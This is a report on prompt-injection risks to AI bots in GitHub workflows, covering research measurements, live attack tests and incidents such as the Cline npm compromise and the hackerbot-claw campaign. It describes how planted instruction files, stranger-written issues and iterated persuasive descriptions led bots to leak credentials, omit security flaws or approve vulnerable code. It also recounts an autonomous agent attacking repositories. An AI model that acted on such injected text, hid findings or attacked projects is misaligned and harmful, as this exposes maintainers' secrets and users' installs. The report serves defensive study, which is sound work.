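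A few bots can merge pull requests. ClawSweeper, used by the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, reviews pull requests and can repair and merge them if a maintainer asks. The author of a pull request can only ask for another review. Maintainers decide whether a change is ready, according to OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*. The bot's AI model has no credentials for changing anything. Ordinary scripts push and merge the code with short-lived tokens, and the project must enable merging first, according to an OpenClaw setup file.

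ZenBusiness, a company that helps people start small businesses, lets a language-model bot merge dependency updates overnight with nobody watching. The bot works only on the company's own repositories. It merges routine updates if the required checks pass and the repository's tests are good enough to catch mistakes, according to ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch*.

None of these projects describes a bot that publishes packages. Khelifi and colleagues found that 29.9% of the task descriptions in their sample called for a change to the repository, but that category combines commits, pull requests, merges and release updates, so the figure doesn't show how many bots work on releases.

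The table shows what a misled bot could do if it had only the authority listed and no other credentials within reach.

| Authority | Possible direct harm | Steps left before the harm reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sorts an issue wrongly or sets off other automation | Code change, review, merge and release |
| Comment | Posts something false or reveals what it can read | Code change, review, merge and release |
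| Review | Approves a bad change | Merge and release |
| Edit files | Adds bad code to a pull request | Review, merge and release |
| Merge | Puts bad code into the default branch | Release |
| Publish | Sends bad code to the registry | Installation by users |

A leak is the exception, because private text does its harm as soon as the bot posts it.

### Two ways to mislead a labelling bot

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a stranger's text can make a workflow do something its maintainers didn't intend, which they call Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script. A labelling bot can be vulnerable to both.

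In Prompt-to-Agent, the text steers the model while it works. For example, someone might report a spelling mistake and add a request to close an unrelated issue. If the model follows the request and has a tool for closing issues, it can close the other issue itself before it returns any labels.

In Prompt-to-Script, the model needs no tools. If a stranger's text leads the model to classify a spelling mistake as a critical crash, an ordinary script applies that label. The script works as written, but its author treated the model's answer as the project's own decision even though a stranger had influenced it.

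A script can check a model's answer before using it, but it has to check every part. In Google's example workflow for its Gemini CLI Action, the model returned labels and the numbers of the issues they belonged to. The script checked the labels, but not whether each number belonged to an issue in the batch the model was sorting. A stranger's issue could therefore have caused the bot to relabel a different issue or a pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but by then more than 100 other workflows had adopted it or a close variant.

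A template from GitHub had a more serious flaw. It used a model to summarise each new issue, then ran a command to post the summary as a comment. The script didn't properly separate the command from the model's text, so the computer could have run part of the summary as another command. A stranger might therefore have been able to run commands through the model, even though it had no tools. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows with the old version, because projects that copied the template don't automatically get the fix.

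### How common the flaws are

To measure how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace listed as AI-assisted or that they found by searching. A language model classified the actions, and the researchers agreed with it on 95.9% of the details they checked in a sample of 100. Almost three in ten actions did not use a language model. Of the rest, 572 used one mainly to produce text, and 160 gave it tools or let it act in some other way. Only 21 of the 1,033 had a setting to control who could call them.

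The researchers then wrote a program to trace where a stranger's text could go in the 13,392 workflows they had collected. The program reads the workflow files without running them. It follows the text of an issue, pull request or comment into a prompt, and the model's answer into any script that uses it. It then discards cases where a guard would stop a stranger, such as a rule that only maintainers can start the workflow.

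Before that last step, 881 workflows had a risky path. An effective guard blocked it in 362 of them (41.1%), and the program flagged the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable. Of those, 343 were previously unknown, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which remained unfixed.

The stranger's text entered through the title or body of an issue in 86.5% of the confirmed cases. Prompt-to-Script accounted for 84.5% and Prompt-to-Agent for 20.8%, with some workflows open to both. The best of four existing scanners caught only 78 of the 496 cases. The comparison favours the new program, because it had found all 496 cases itself, but the older tools also traced the text only as far as the prompt and didn't follow the model's answer into later scripts.

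Most of the effective guards came with the action, and only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective check that their authors had added, so an action's default settings probably matter a great deal. Of the 5,212 workflows that used Claude Code Action, only 13 were confirmed cases, or about one in 400. GitHub's ai-inference action sends a prompt to a model and has no caller check. Of the 795 workflows that used it, 393 were confirmed cases, or almost half. Part of the difference must come from what people use the two actions for, since GitHub's own template used ai-inference to summarise strangers' issues.

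This may also explain why Ogenrwot and colleagues found restrictions on who could start a workflow so much more often. They counted only named coding agents, not general-purpose model actions, which probably include ai-inference.

Wang and colleagues gave priority to reporting 187 of the previously unknown cases, all in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. For 102 of them, the repository offered no private way to report a security problem, so the researchers asked the maintainers to provide one and didn't publish the details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote their paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. Twelve of the responses concerned repositories with fewer than 20 stars. The lack of other responses is hard to interpret, since some projects may be inactive and others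 may have fixed the problem without replying.

### What "exploitable" means

Wang and colleagues call a workflow exploitable if an outsider's text can reach the model and no effective guard prevents it from influencing what the workflow does next. Their program treats any outsider's text in the prompt as able to influence the model's answer, but live tests are needed to show whether current models obey such text. The figure of 496 therefore counts workflows without an effective guard, and an attack on any one of them might still fail.

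Because the program reads files without running them, it may also count a path as open when a repository policy, a missing secret or a workflow that always fails closes it in practice. It can also miss cases if it doesn't recognise an action or can't follow a complicated script. The researchers checked 400 reports made only by the older scanners and found 13 real cases that the program had missed. The count will also go out of date quickly, because projects often abandon these bots. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories remove all their detected agent workflows within three months of adopting the first.

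Exploiting a workflow doesn't necessarily let an attacker tamper with a release. In 78.8% of the confirmed cases, the workflow could change something on GitHub, but this includes labels and comments. It could run commands or other tools in 61.9% of cases, write files in 16.3% and send data over the network in 0.8%. Wang and colleagues have no category for publishing a package. The old version of GitHub's summary template had a serious flaw that could have let a stranger run commands, but its token could only read the code, use the model and write to issues, so an attacker could not have used it to change the source or publish a new version.

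To get harmful code to users, an attacker would also need a release credential in the same run, permission to change code that is released without further review, or a way to tamper with files that a release workflow uses later. Wang and colleagues didn't count how many of the 496 workflows offered any of these. Limiting the token's permissions did not always protect a release, because of the build-cache gap that GitHub closed by default in June 2026.

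## How often bots are misled by what strangers submit

The unguarded workflows that Wang and colleagues found are dangerous only if the models in them act on what strangers write. In live tests, newer models mostly ignored instructions that strangers wrote in an issue or pull request, but several still followed instructions in a file that came with the stranger's code. A contributor can also get a reviewing bot to approve bad code without giving it any instructions, by arguing persuasively enough for the change.

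### Live tests in throwaway repositories

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run real workflows on GitHub. For each run, it creates a new public repository, installs the workflow, submits a harmful issue or pull request and waits for the bot to finish. It then checks the result and deletes the repository. For most attacks, an ordinary script can check for the effect, such as a secret in a public comment. A script can't easily detect whether a review missed a planted flaw, so a language model judged those cases and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

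They tried eleven attack scenarios on bots from four providers: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and the open-source coding agent Cline. Not every scenario applied to every bot, which left 23 combinations. The attack worked against at least one model in 15 of these.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Worked against at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
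| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Reveal private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the project's AI bill | 4 | 4 |

Every provider's bot failed at least one test that the researchers rated as high severity. For Anthropic and OpenAI, these failures came from older models. Cline's bot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 2024, listed the owner's private repositories where anyone who could read the issue would see them.

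The billing attack also worked on some of the newer models, perhaps because it only requires a bot to keep working. One pull request cost the owner $1.11 in Claude Opus 4.7 charges. When the model refused, the owner still paid $0.32, because the model had to read the long text first.

All these bots started work on an outsider's contribution without waiting for a maintainer. A project that requires approval for each outsider's run, or keeps Claude Code Action's default limit on who can start it, is exposed only after someone with permission approves or starts the run.

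### Instruction files that arrive with the contribution

Many projects keep an instruction file that tells AI agents how to run the tests or which style to follow. The Claude, Codex and Gemini tools each look for a file with a particular name. Before a bot reviews a pull request, the workflow usually copies the project's files as they would look after the merge, so if a stranger's change includes an instruction file, the copy does too. The tool then loads that file and presents it to the model as the maintainers' guidance, although no maintainer has accepted it.

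Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with putting text in the pull request or issue itself. The table leaves out the billing attack and the tests on Cline.

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
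| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted everything in the pull request or issue, but seven followed the instruction files. The researchers also tested those seven with identical requests in a file and in the pull request's description. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the request worked in the file and failed in the description, so the models' general resistance to harmful requests can't by itself explain the results.

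Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, failed both file tests. The experiment can't show whether the difference came from training, general ability or the instructions each tool gives its model, and two file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

For the Gemini tests, the researchers switched the workflow to the privileged `pull_request_target` event to give it the project's secrets. A project that uses the ordinary `pull_request` event wouldn't expose its Gemini key this way, but an instruction file could still distort the review.

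The same problem appeared outside GitHub. Two file attacks on Claude Code worked in all five runs on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attempt to steal a token through the pull request's description failed every time on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five runs on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owners' guidance, though they didn't confirm this.

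### What five runs can show

The researchers ran each attack five times against each model. On GitHub, each attack worked against a given model either every time or never, but five runs are too few to establish the true success rate precisely. A bot with a 43% chance of obeying on each run would still resist all five attempts about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%.

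In a separate check, Isbarov and colleagues had a model reword two attacks ten times each and tried every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, both as an instruction file and as a description. All the instruction files worked and all the descriptions failed, which makes it less likely that the results depended on exact wording. Each version ran only once, so the check adds little to what is known about the failure rate of any particular text.

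The failures in the table may also be out of date, because the models and workflows may have changed since they were tested. The researchers told the affected providers about the flaws, and any of them may since have altered its tool.

### Why simulated tests misjudged the outcome

Most earlier tests of prompt injection simulated the agent's tools. When the model called a tool, a test program returned a prepared answer instead of running a real command. This takes less work than creating a repository for every attempt, but it leaves out details that can determine whether an attack works.

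Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best simulator at finding them, missed ten of the 14 (71.4%) and predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that all 69 would fail. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because most of the attacks failed.

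Many of the misses occurred because the simulated machine lacked a settings file. On a real runner, the step that copies the project's files can leave the repository's token in that file. When a model followed the attacker's instructions and looked for the file in the simulation, it found nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The false alarms came from protections that the simulation lacked, such as a sandbox that hides secrets or blocks connections to outside servers.

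One attack failed when the researchers tried it as an outsider, though it would have looked very serious in a simulation. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, it caused a bot that repairs failed tests to move a release's version marker to unreviewed code. In the outsider's attempt, the workflow never started because it checks for a detail that GitHub doesn't supply when the change comes from a fork.

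None of the three simulators was designed for GitHub workflows. A simulator that reproduced the runner's files and GitHub's rules would do better, but until one exists, a maintainer can't use a model's score on a simulated test to predict what a particular bot will do.

### Reviews that miss the flaw

An attacker can make a reviewing bot omit a security flaw from its review without the bot leaking a secret or changing the repository. In one GitInject test, Claude reported a planted flaw in a security module when the pull request contained no instruction file, but left it out when the attacker's instruction file was present. Removing the bot's tools doesn't prevent this, because a model can omit a finding without using them.

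An attacker may be able to mislead a bot by describing code as safe, without giving it any instruction. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a description of code can change a model's judgement of it. The study gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, with prompts that ranged from neutral to a firm statement that certain kinds of flaw were absent. GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files after the neutral prompt and 3.6% after the firm statement. The rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 95.7% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

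The high starting figures overstate how well the models detect vulnerabilities, because with the neutral prompt five of the six also flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. Of the alarms on those files that the researchers checked, about a quarter identified real but unrelated bugs, and the rest were false. Even Claude Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in only 54% of the vulnerable files it flagged. GPT-4o mini went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight models, with such cues mainly changing how readily a model flagged code rather than how well it distinguished sound code from vulnerable code.

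Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two complete review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on private copies of 20 real projects. They proposed changes that would reintroduce 33 vulnerabilities the projects had already fixed. These changes should have been easier to catch, since the reviewer could see from the project's history that they undid a security fix.

When changes had a bland description, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 it reviewed and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. A bug in CodeRabbit's software caused its three approvals. Formulaic reassurances, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, gave the attacker no reliable advantage in 264 tests. Some backfired because the reviewer detected that they contradicted the code or treated them as a sign of manipulation.

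Detailed arguments worked much better. A language model wrote one for each change, and the tools approved 15 of the 33 on the first try. The model then revised each rejected description up to ten times in response to the reviewer's objections, which brought the total to 32. Four of the 33 had already passed with a bland description, so persuasion accounts for at most 28 of the approvals. When the researchers repeated the successful reviews, Claude Code approved the change again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

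Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. If the project's review set-up is public or the tool is available to anyone, an attacker can test versions privately, and the maintainers see only the one that passed. Resubmitting the same rejected change was much less effective with the same number of reviews, so luck doesn't explain the result.

An approval from one of these tools is advice, and a person, a test or another scanner might still stop the change. That protection is weaker when maintainers approve changes because an agent did, as Lamb saw at DataFusion.

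The evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples. This is consistent with the failure of the formulaic reassurances. Success may depend on whether the attacker can revise the text after each rejection. If so, tests with a fixed set of misleading comments will overstate how safe reviewers are.

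Hiding the contributor's explanation from the reviewer helped a lot. After Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the pull request descriptions, Claude Code again rejected 12 of its 17 changes. When they also removed the commit messages and code comments, it rejected four of the remaining five. It had approved the last one from the start. However, a reviewer without the description may not know what an honest change is supposed to do.

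### Published figures for newer models

The largest public test of prompt injection is a recurring competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm, with government institutes and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an early round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action and then give a final answer that concealed it.

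All 13 models failed in some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average failure rate was 2.51% for coding agents and 4.82% for agents using other tools. Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so their task was easier than that of most real attackers.

Many tasks can be vulnerable even when the success rate per attempt is low. Contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried on Claude Opus 4.5. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

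The laboratories have since published figures for newer models. The figures in the table come from reports by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder and TechRepublic on the laboratories' own documents.

| Model and date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
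| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 family, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests of text reached through tools | 2.94% to 3.77% |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because the tests differ in tasks, attackers and number of attempts. Comparisons between models from one company can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, but the later Opus 4.8 failed 2.09% of the time in the coding test reported with Fable 5, probably because the attacks had become harder. OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its own test environments, as TechRepublic points out, so they don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

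In the graphical-interface test, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30. The lower actual rate suggests that attacks succeed quickly on some tasks but take many more attempts on others. With Anthropic's safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

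The companies also differ in how much they disclose. As of June 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, according to VentureBeat, while Google had published none for Gemini 3. Maintainers choosing a Gemini bot therefore had no company figures to compare with its poor results with instruction files. Several of the models in the table already have successors. Anthropic announced the latest successor to Fable 5 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

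### Whether better models will be enough

The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, released about two months later. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim because a rate can be very low without reaching zero. Even no failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.9%, calculated by the method used for the five-run tests.

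Companies can apparently train models to resist injection better without making them smarter overall, which is a reason for optimism. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection. The model's family mattered more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did slightly better on the Gray Swan benchmark, scoring 2.0% to Fable 5's 2.8% (lower is better).

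But attackers learn too, and an attack that works on one model often works on others. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues tried them on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers concluded that developers also need to limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can try many projects. At 0.5% per attempt, one attempt on each of 1,000 bots would mislead about five.

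Instruction files are a harder case because the model may not be able to tell who wrote them. An owner can have a good reason to tell a reviewing bot to ignore a certain kind of warning, and a stranger can write exactly the same sentence. If the tool presents both as the owner's guidance, no model can tell them apart, however capable it is. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did resist the files in GitInject, so a model can reject some requests whatever their apparent source. But a model that rejected every such request would also ignore the real owners, making the file useless. The workflow can determine which files came from the contributor, so the more dependable fix is for the software around the model to use that information.

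A persuasive description may contain no instruction for the model to refuse, only a false argument about what the code does. A more capable reviewer is probably better at checking that argument against the code, but an attacker can still test and revise the argument on the same reviewer beforehand. The competition figures are little help in estimating how often such a carefully revised argument would succeed.

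Newer tests are beginning to cover the software that runs a model as well as the model itself. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026. The report also describes a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, that now offers large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software that runs their models.

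## From a triage bot to a published package, compared with the older routes

On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen release credential to publish an unauthorised version of the AI coding tool Cline on npm. The credential had probably leaked through an AI triage bot that the project had removed eight days earlier. Most other steps in the attack had been used before in compromises without a language model, so the case is a good test of how much a bot adds to the older routes.

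### Cline: a bot open to everyone and a token that stayed valid

Cline is an open-source coding agent that Isbarov and colleagues later included in their tests. It is available as a command-line program on npm and as an extension for code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. The extension has more than five million installs.

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a bot to respond to new issues. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code Action. The maintainers had switched off the action's default limit on who can start it, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue. They had also allowed the model to run commands and edit files.

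Within days the security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the wording of an issue could make the bot run a stranger's code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists his attempts to tell the company. On 1 January he filed a private report on GitHub and sent an email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline fixed the problem within 30 minutes, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The team removed its review and triage bots, stopped its publishing workflows from using the build cache and began replacing its credentials.

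On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and had found no unauthorised release in an audit going back to 21 December. But during the replacement someone at Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

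An unknown person used that token at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package now had an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant, without asking the user. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, according to its security advisory (OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026). The unauthorised version had been live for about eight hours. Cline then revoked the right token.

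Outsiders noticed the release much sooner. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, a company that sells workflow security, flagged it after 14 minutes. Its monitoring system detected that a user account had published this version by hand, whereas a workflow had published the earlier ones, and that the provenance attestation was missing. The bad version was downloaded about 4,000 times. As with crossenv, some of those downloads may have come from mirrors, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

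Cline seems to have been using trusted publishing, a safer way to publish, before the attack. Likhith found that earlier releases had used it, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the stolen token as a way around it. The advisory, however, suggests that Cline adopted it only after the attack. Most likely, the project was using trusted publishing but had left an old token that could still publish.

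The advisory rates the incident as low severity, which is fair for what happened. Likhith is more concerned, because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine, and older versions had a serious flaw. However, the script requested the latest version, which presumably had the fix. The rating is low because of what this attacker chose to publish, but they could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

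### How a bot without release rights could lead to a release

The triage bot had no release credential. Its repository token had restricted permissions, and the only valuable secret it received directly was its Claude API key. A maintainer who looked only at the bot's own permissions might have concluded that a misled bot could do little worse than run up a bill for Claude.

The build cache linked the triage bot to a more powerful workflow. At the time, workflows started by outsiders could still write to this cache. Another Cline workflow built and published a preview version every night, reusing cached dependencies to save time. Willison (2026) explains that the triage and nightly workflows used the same cache entry. If a stranger got the bot to save a tampered file there, the next nightly run would load it with the publishing credentials present.

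Those credentials were meant for previews, but they could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline published its preview and main extensions under one identity. On npm, the previews and ordinary releases were versions of the same package. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases, and the production workflow didn't use the cache, but neither precaution could stop someone who had the nightly token.

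Khan recommended removing the bot's ability to run commands, keeping the cache out of any workflow that holds release credentials, and publishing previews under separate names with separate credentials. Any one of these measures, or keeping the default limit on who could start the bot, would have broken this path to an ordinary release. GitHub's June 2026 change to the cache should now block the same path in projects that haven't turned that change off, because an outsider's issue started the bot's workflow.

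### The evidence that the bot was the way in

Khan kept checking Cline's public workflow logs after he reported the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in an unusual way, which suggested someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps with a demonstration tool Khan had published. He called the triage bot "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had started there.

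*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, is more definite. It concludes that the thief used the flaw Khan had found while Khan was still trying to report it privately. The thief's GitHub history also showed that the thief had compromised a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The investigation dates the theft of the credentials to the evening of 27 January, US Eastern time, four days before the first failure Khan noticed. Both accounts can be right if the failures came from later attempts or from somebody else.

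Other accounts are more careful. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the bot.

The bot was probably the entry point, but this hasn't been proven. It was open to everyone for 50 days, and in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository it followed his instructions every time. Someone apparently tampered with the cache, and the nightly workflow that used the cache held an npm token. But a flaw in another Cline workflow could have given an attacker the same access to the cache, and the public evidence doesn't rule out that route.

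Snyk writes that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. The disclosure had already led to the bot's removal, so the token must have leaked before that. Once the bot was gone, only revoking the right token could have prevented the release.

### Demonstrations on other projects' bots

The kind of mistake Cline made was already publicly known when Khan reported it. In December 2025 the security firm Aikido described a pattern it called PromptPwnd, in which a workflow puts a stranger's text into a model's prompt and also gives the model powerful tools and valuable secrets. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows of this kind. Only a collaborator could start some of them, but any user could start others by opening an issue. Khan points out that Cline's bot had exactly the settings Aikido warned about. An attacker could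 therefore have found the bot without knowing about his private report.

Aikido's main example was the bot that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI. The bot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Using a private copy with test credentials, Daelman got it to write its own secrets into the public text of an issue. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was still working with other companies on similar flaws and withheld some of its evidence.

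In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that one pattern of attack worked against agents from three vendors: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Text in a pull request, an issue or a comment led each agent to reveal credentials through GitHub itself. For the Copilot attack to work, the victim had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent.

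All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw as critical, paid Guan's team $100 and blocked one of the tools the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan thought the fixes left the main problem unsolved, because the agents still had access to powerful tools and secrets while reading strangers' text. He expected a modified attack to get past Anthropic's fix but hadn't tried one.

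In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub action that could let an attacker take over a repository with a single malicious issue. In November, with OpenAI's consent, Worty and Madder (2026) reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they could start from the issue-labelling bot in OpenAI's Codex repository and gain control over what the project published on npm.

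Skilled researchers chose these targets and had time to work on them. Their results show how far an attacker can get by misleading a bot, but not how often criminals try this or succeed.

### hackerbot-claw: the bots refused, the scripts obeyed

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw quickly went through many well-known repositories, looking for exploitable workflows. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

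*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets. It says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four of them, and in another that it ran in at least six. Datadog, a monitoring company and one of the targets, later examined the account's activity log. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories.

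Most of the attacks used workflow flaws that a warning on the Openwall mailing list called common misconfigurations. Some workflows ran an outsider's code with the project's own permissions. Others inserted a branch or file name into a command, so that part of the name ran as a command too. The attacker may have been an AI agent, but a person could have exploited these flaws just as easily.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. A workflow ran the attacker's code and exposed a powerful access token. Nineteen minutes later the attacker was changing the repository directly. The attacker then made it private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to Trivy's editor extension on Open VSX.

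Aqua cleaned up but didn't replace all its credentials at once. Three weeks later the same actor used tokens from the first break-in to attack Trivy's GitHub action, the component other projects use to run the scanner. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) reports that the actor redirected 76 of the action's 77 version tags to a program that stole credentials, so even projects that had stayed on an old version ran the program. Both Trivy and Cline were attacked a second time because a stolen credential had survived the cleanup, though the attacker at Trivy didn't need an AI maintainer bot.

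hackerbot-claw did try to mislead two such bots, and both refused. One reviewed pull requests for a project called ambient-code/platform. The attacker submitted a new version of the project's instruction file, which told the bot to change the readme, commit the change and post an approval. The project had made this easy. Anyone could start the bot, which ran with the project's rights and loaded the contributor's file as the owners' guidance. But the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack and opened its review with a warning. The attacker then tried a subtler version that looked like normal review policy, and the bot rejected that as well. It had no tools for editing or committing, so it couldn't have changed the code even if misled, though it could have posted the false approval.

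The other bot sorted issues for Datadog. The attacker opened two issues telling the bot to relabel every open issue and to add a name to the file that lists who must review which code. Claude refused both times. Hamsen and colleagues add that even a misled bot could not have reached sensitive secrets or changed the project's code.

The language model resisted the attack in those issues, but less than two hours before the first of them, on the same morning, the attacker had succeeded in another Datadog repository, where a conventional workflow script pasted file names into a command. The attacker gained enough access to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's rules for all its repositories blocked changes to the main branch and release tags, and the workflow held no critical secrets.

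The refusals are encouraging, but there were only four, and the Datadog issues were crude, openly telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Khan's wording looked more like a routine technical message, and it misled Claude Opus 4.5 in every test. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of misleading Claude Opus 4.6 at least once, and a 40.7% chance with Sonnet 4.5. Both models are several releases old, but many projects probably don't update their bots promptly.

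### Campaigns that needed no bot

On 1 September 2026 somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, nearly all within 45 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's 29 October article on the campaign. The posts came from 74 accounts. Many of these accounts had genuine development histories, so the attacker had probably hijacked them. Each post contained a command that a person reading the page would not see.

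Researchers at the security firm Radware found the posts while studying prompt injection, but these commands were aimed at the shell, the program that executes a workflow's commands, rather than at a model. They could work only where a workflow pasted a stranger's text directly into a script. Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases but couldn't say whether the attacker had changed any code. The targets included Trivy again and the Homebrew repository whose merge bot had failed in 2021.

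An attacker can gain write access to a repository with a single comment, even when no AI is involved. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* describes an April 2026 attack on the elementary-data project. An account two days old commented on an old pull request, and a badly written workflow ran part of the comment as a command. The attacker obtained a token that could write to the repository and used it to push a commit that appeared to come from GitHub's own automation.

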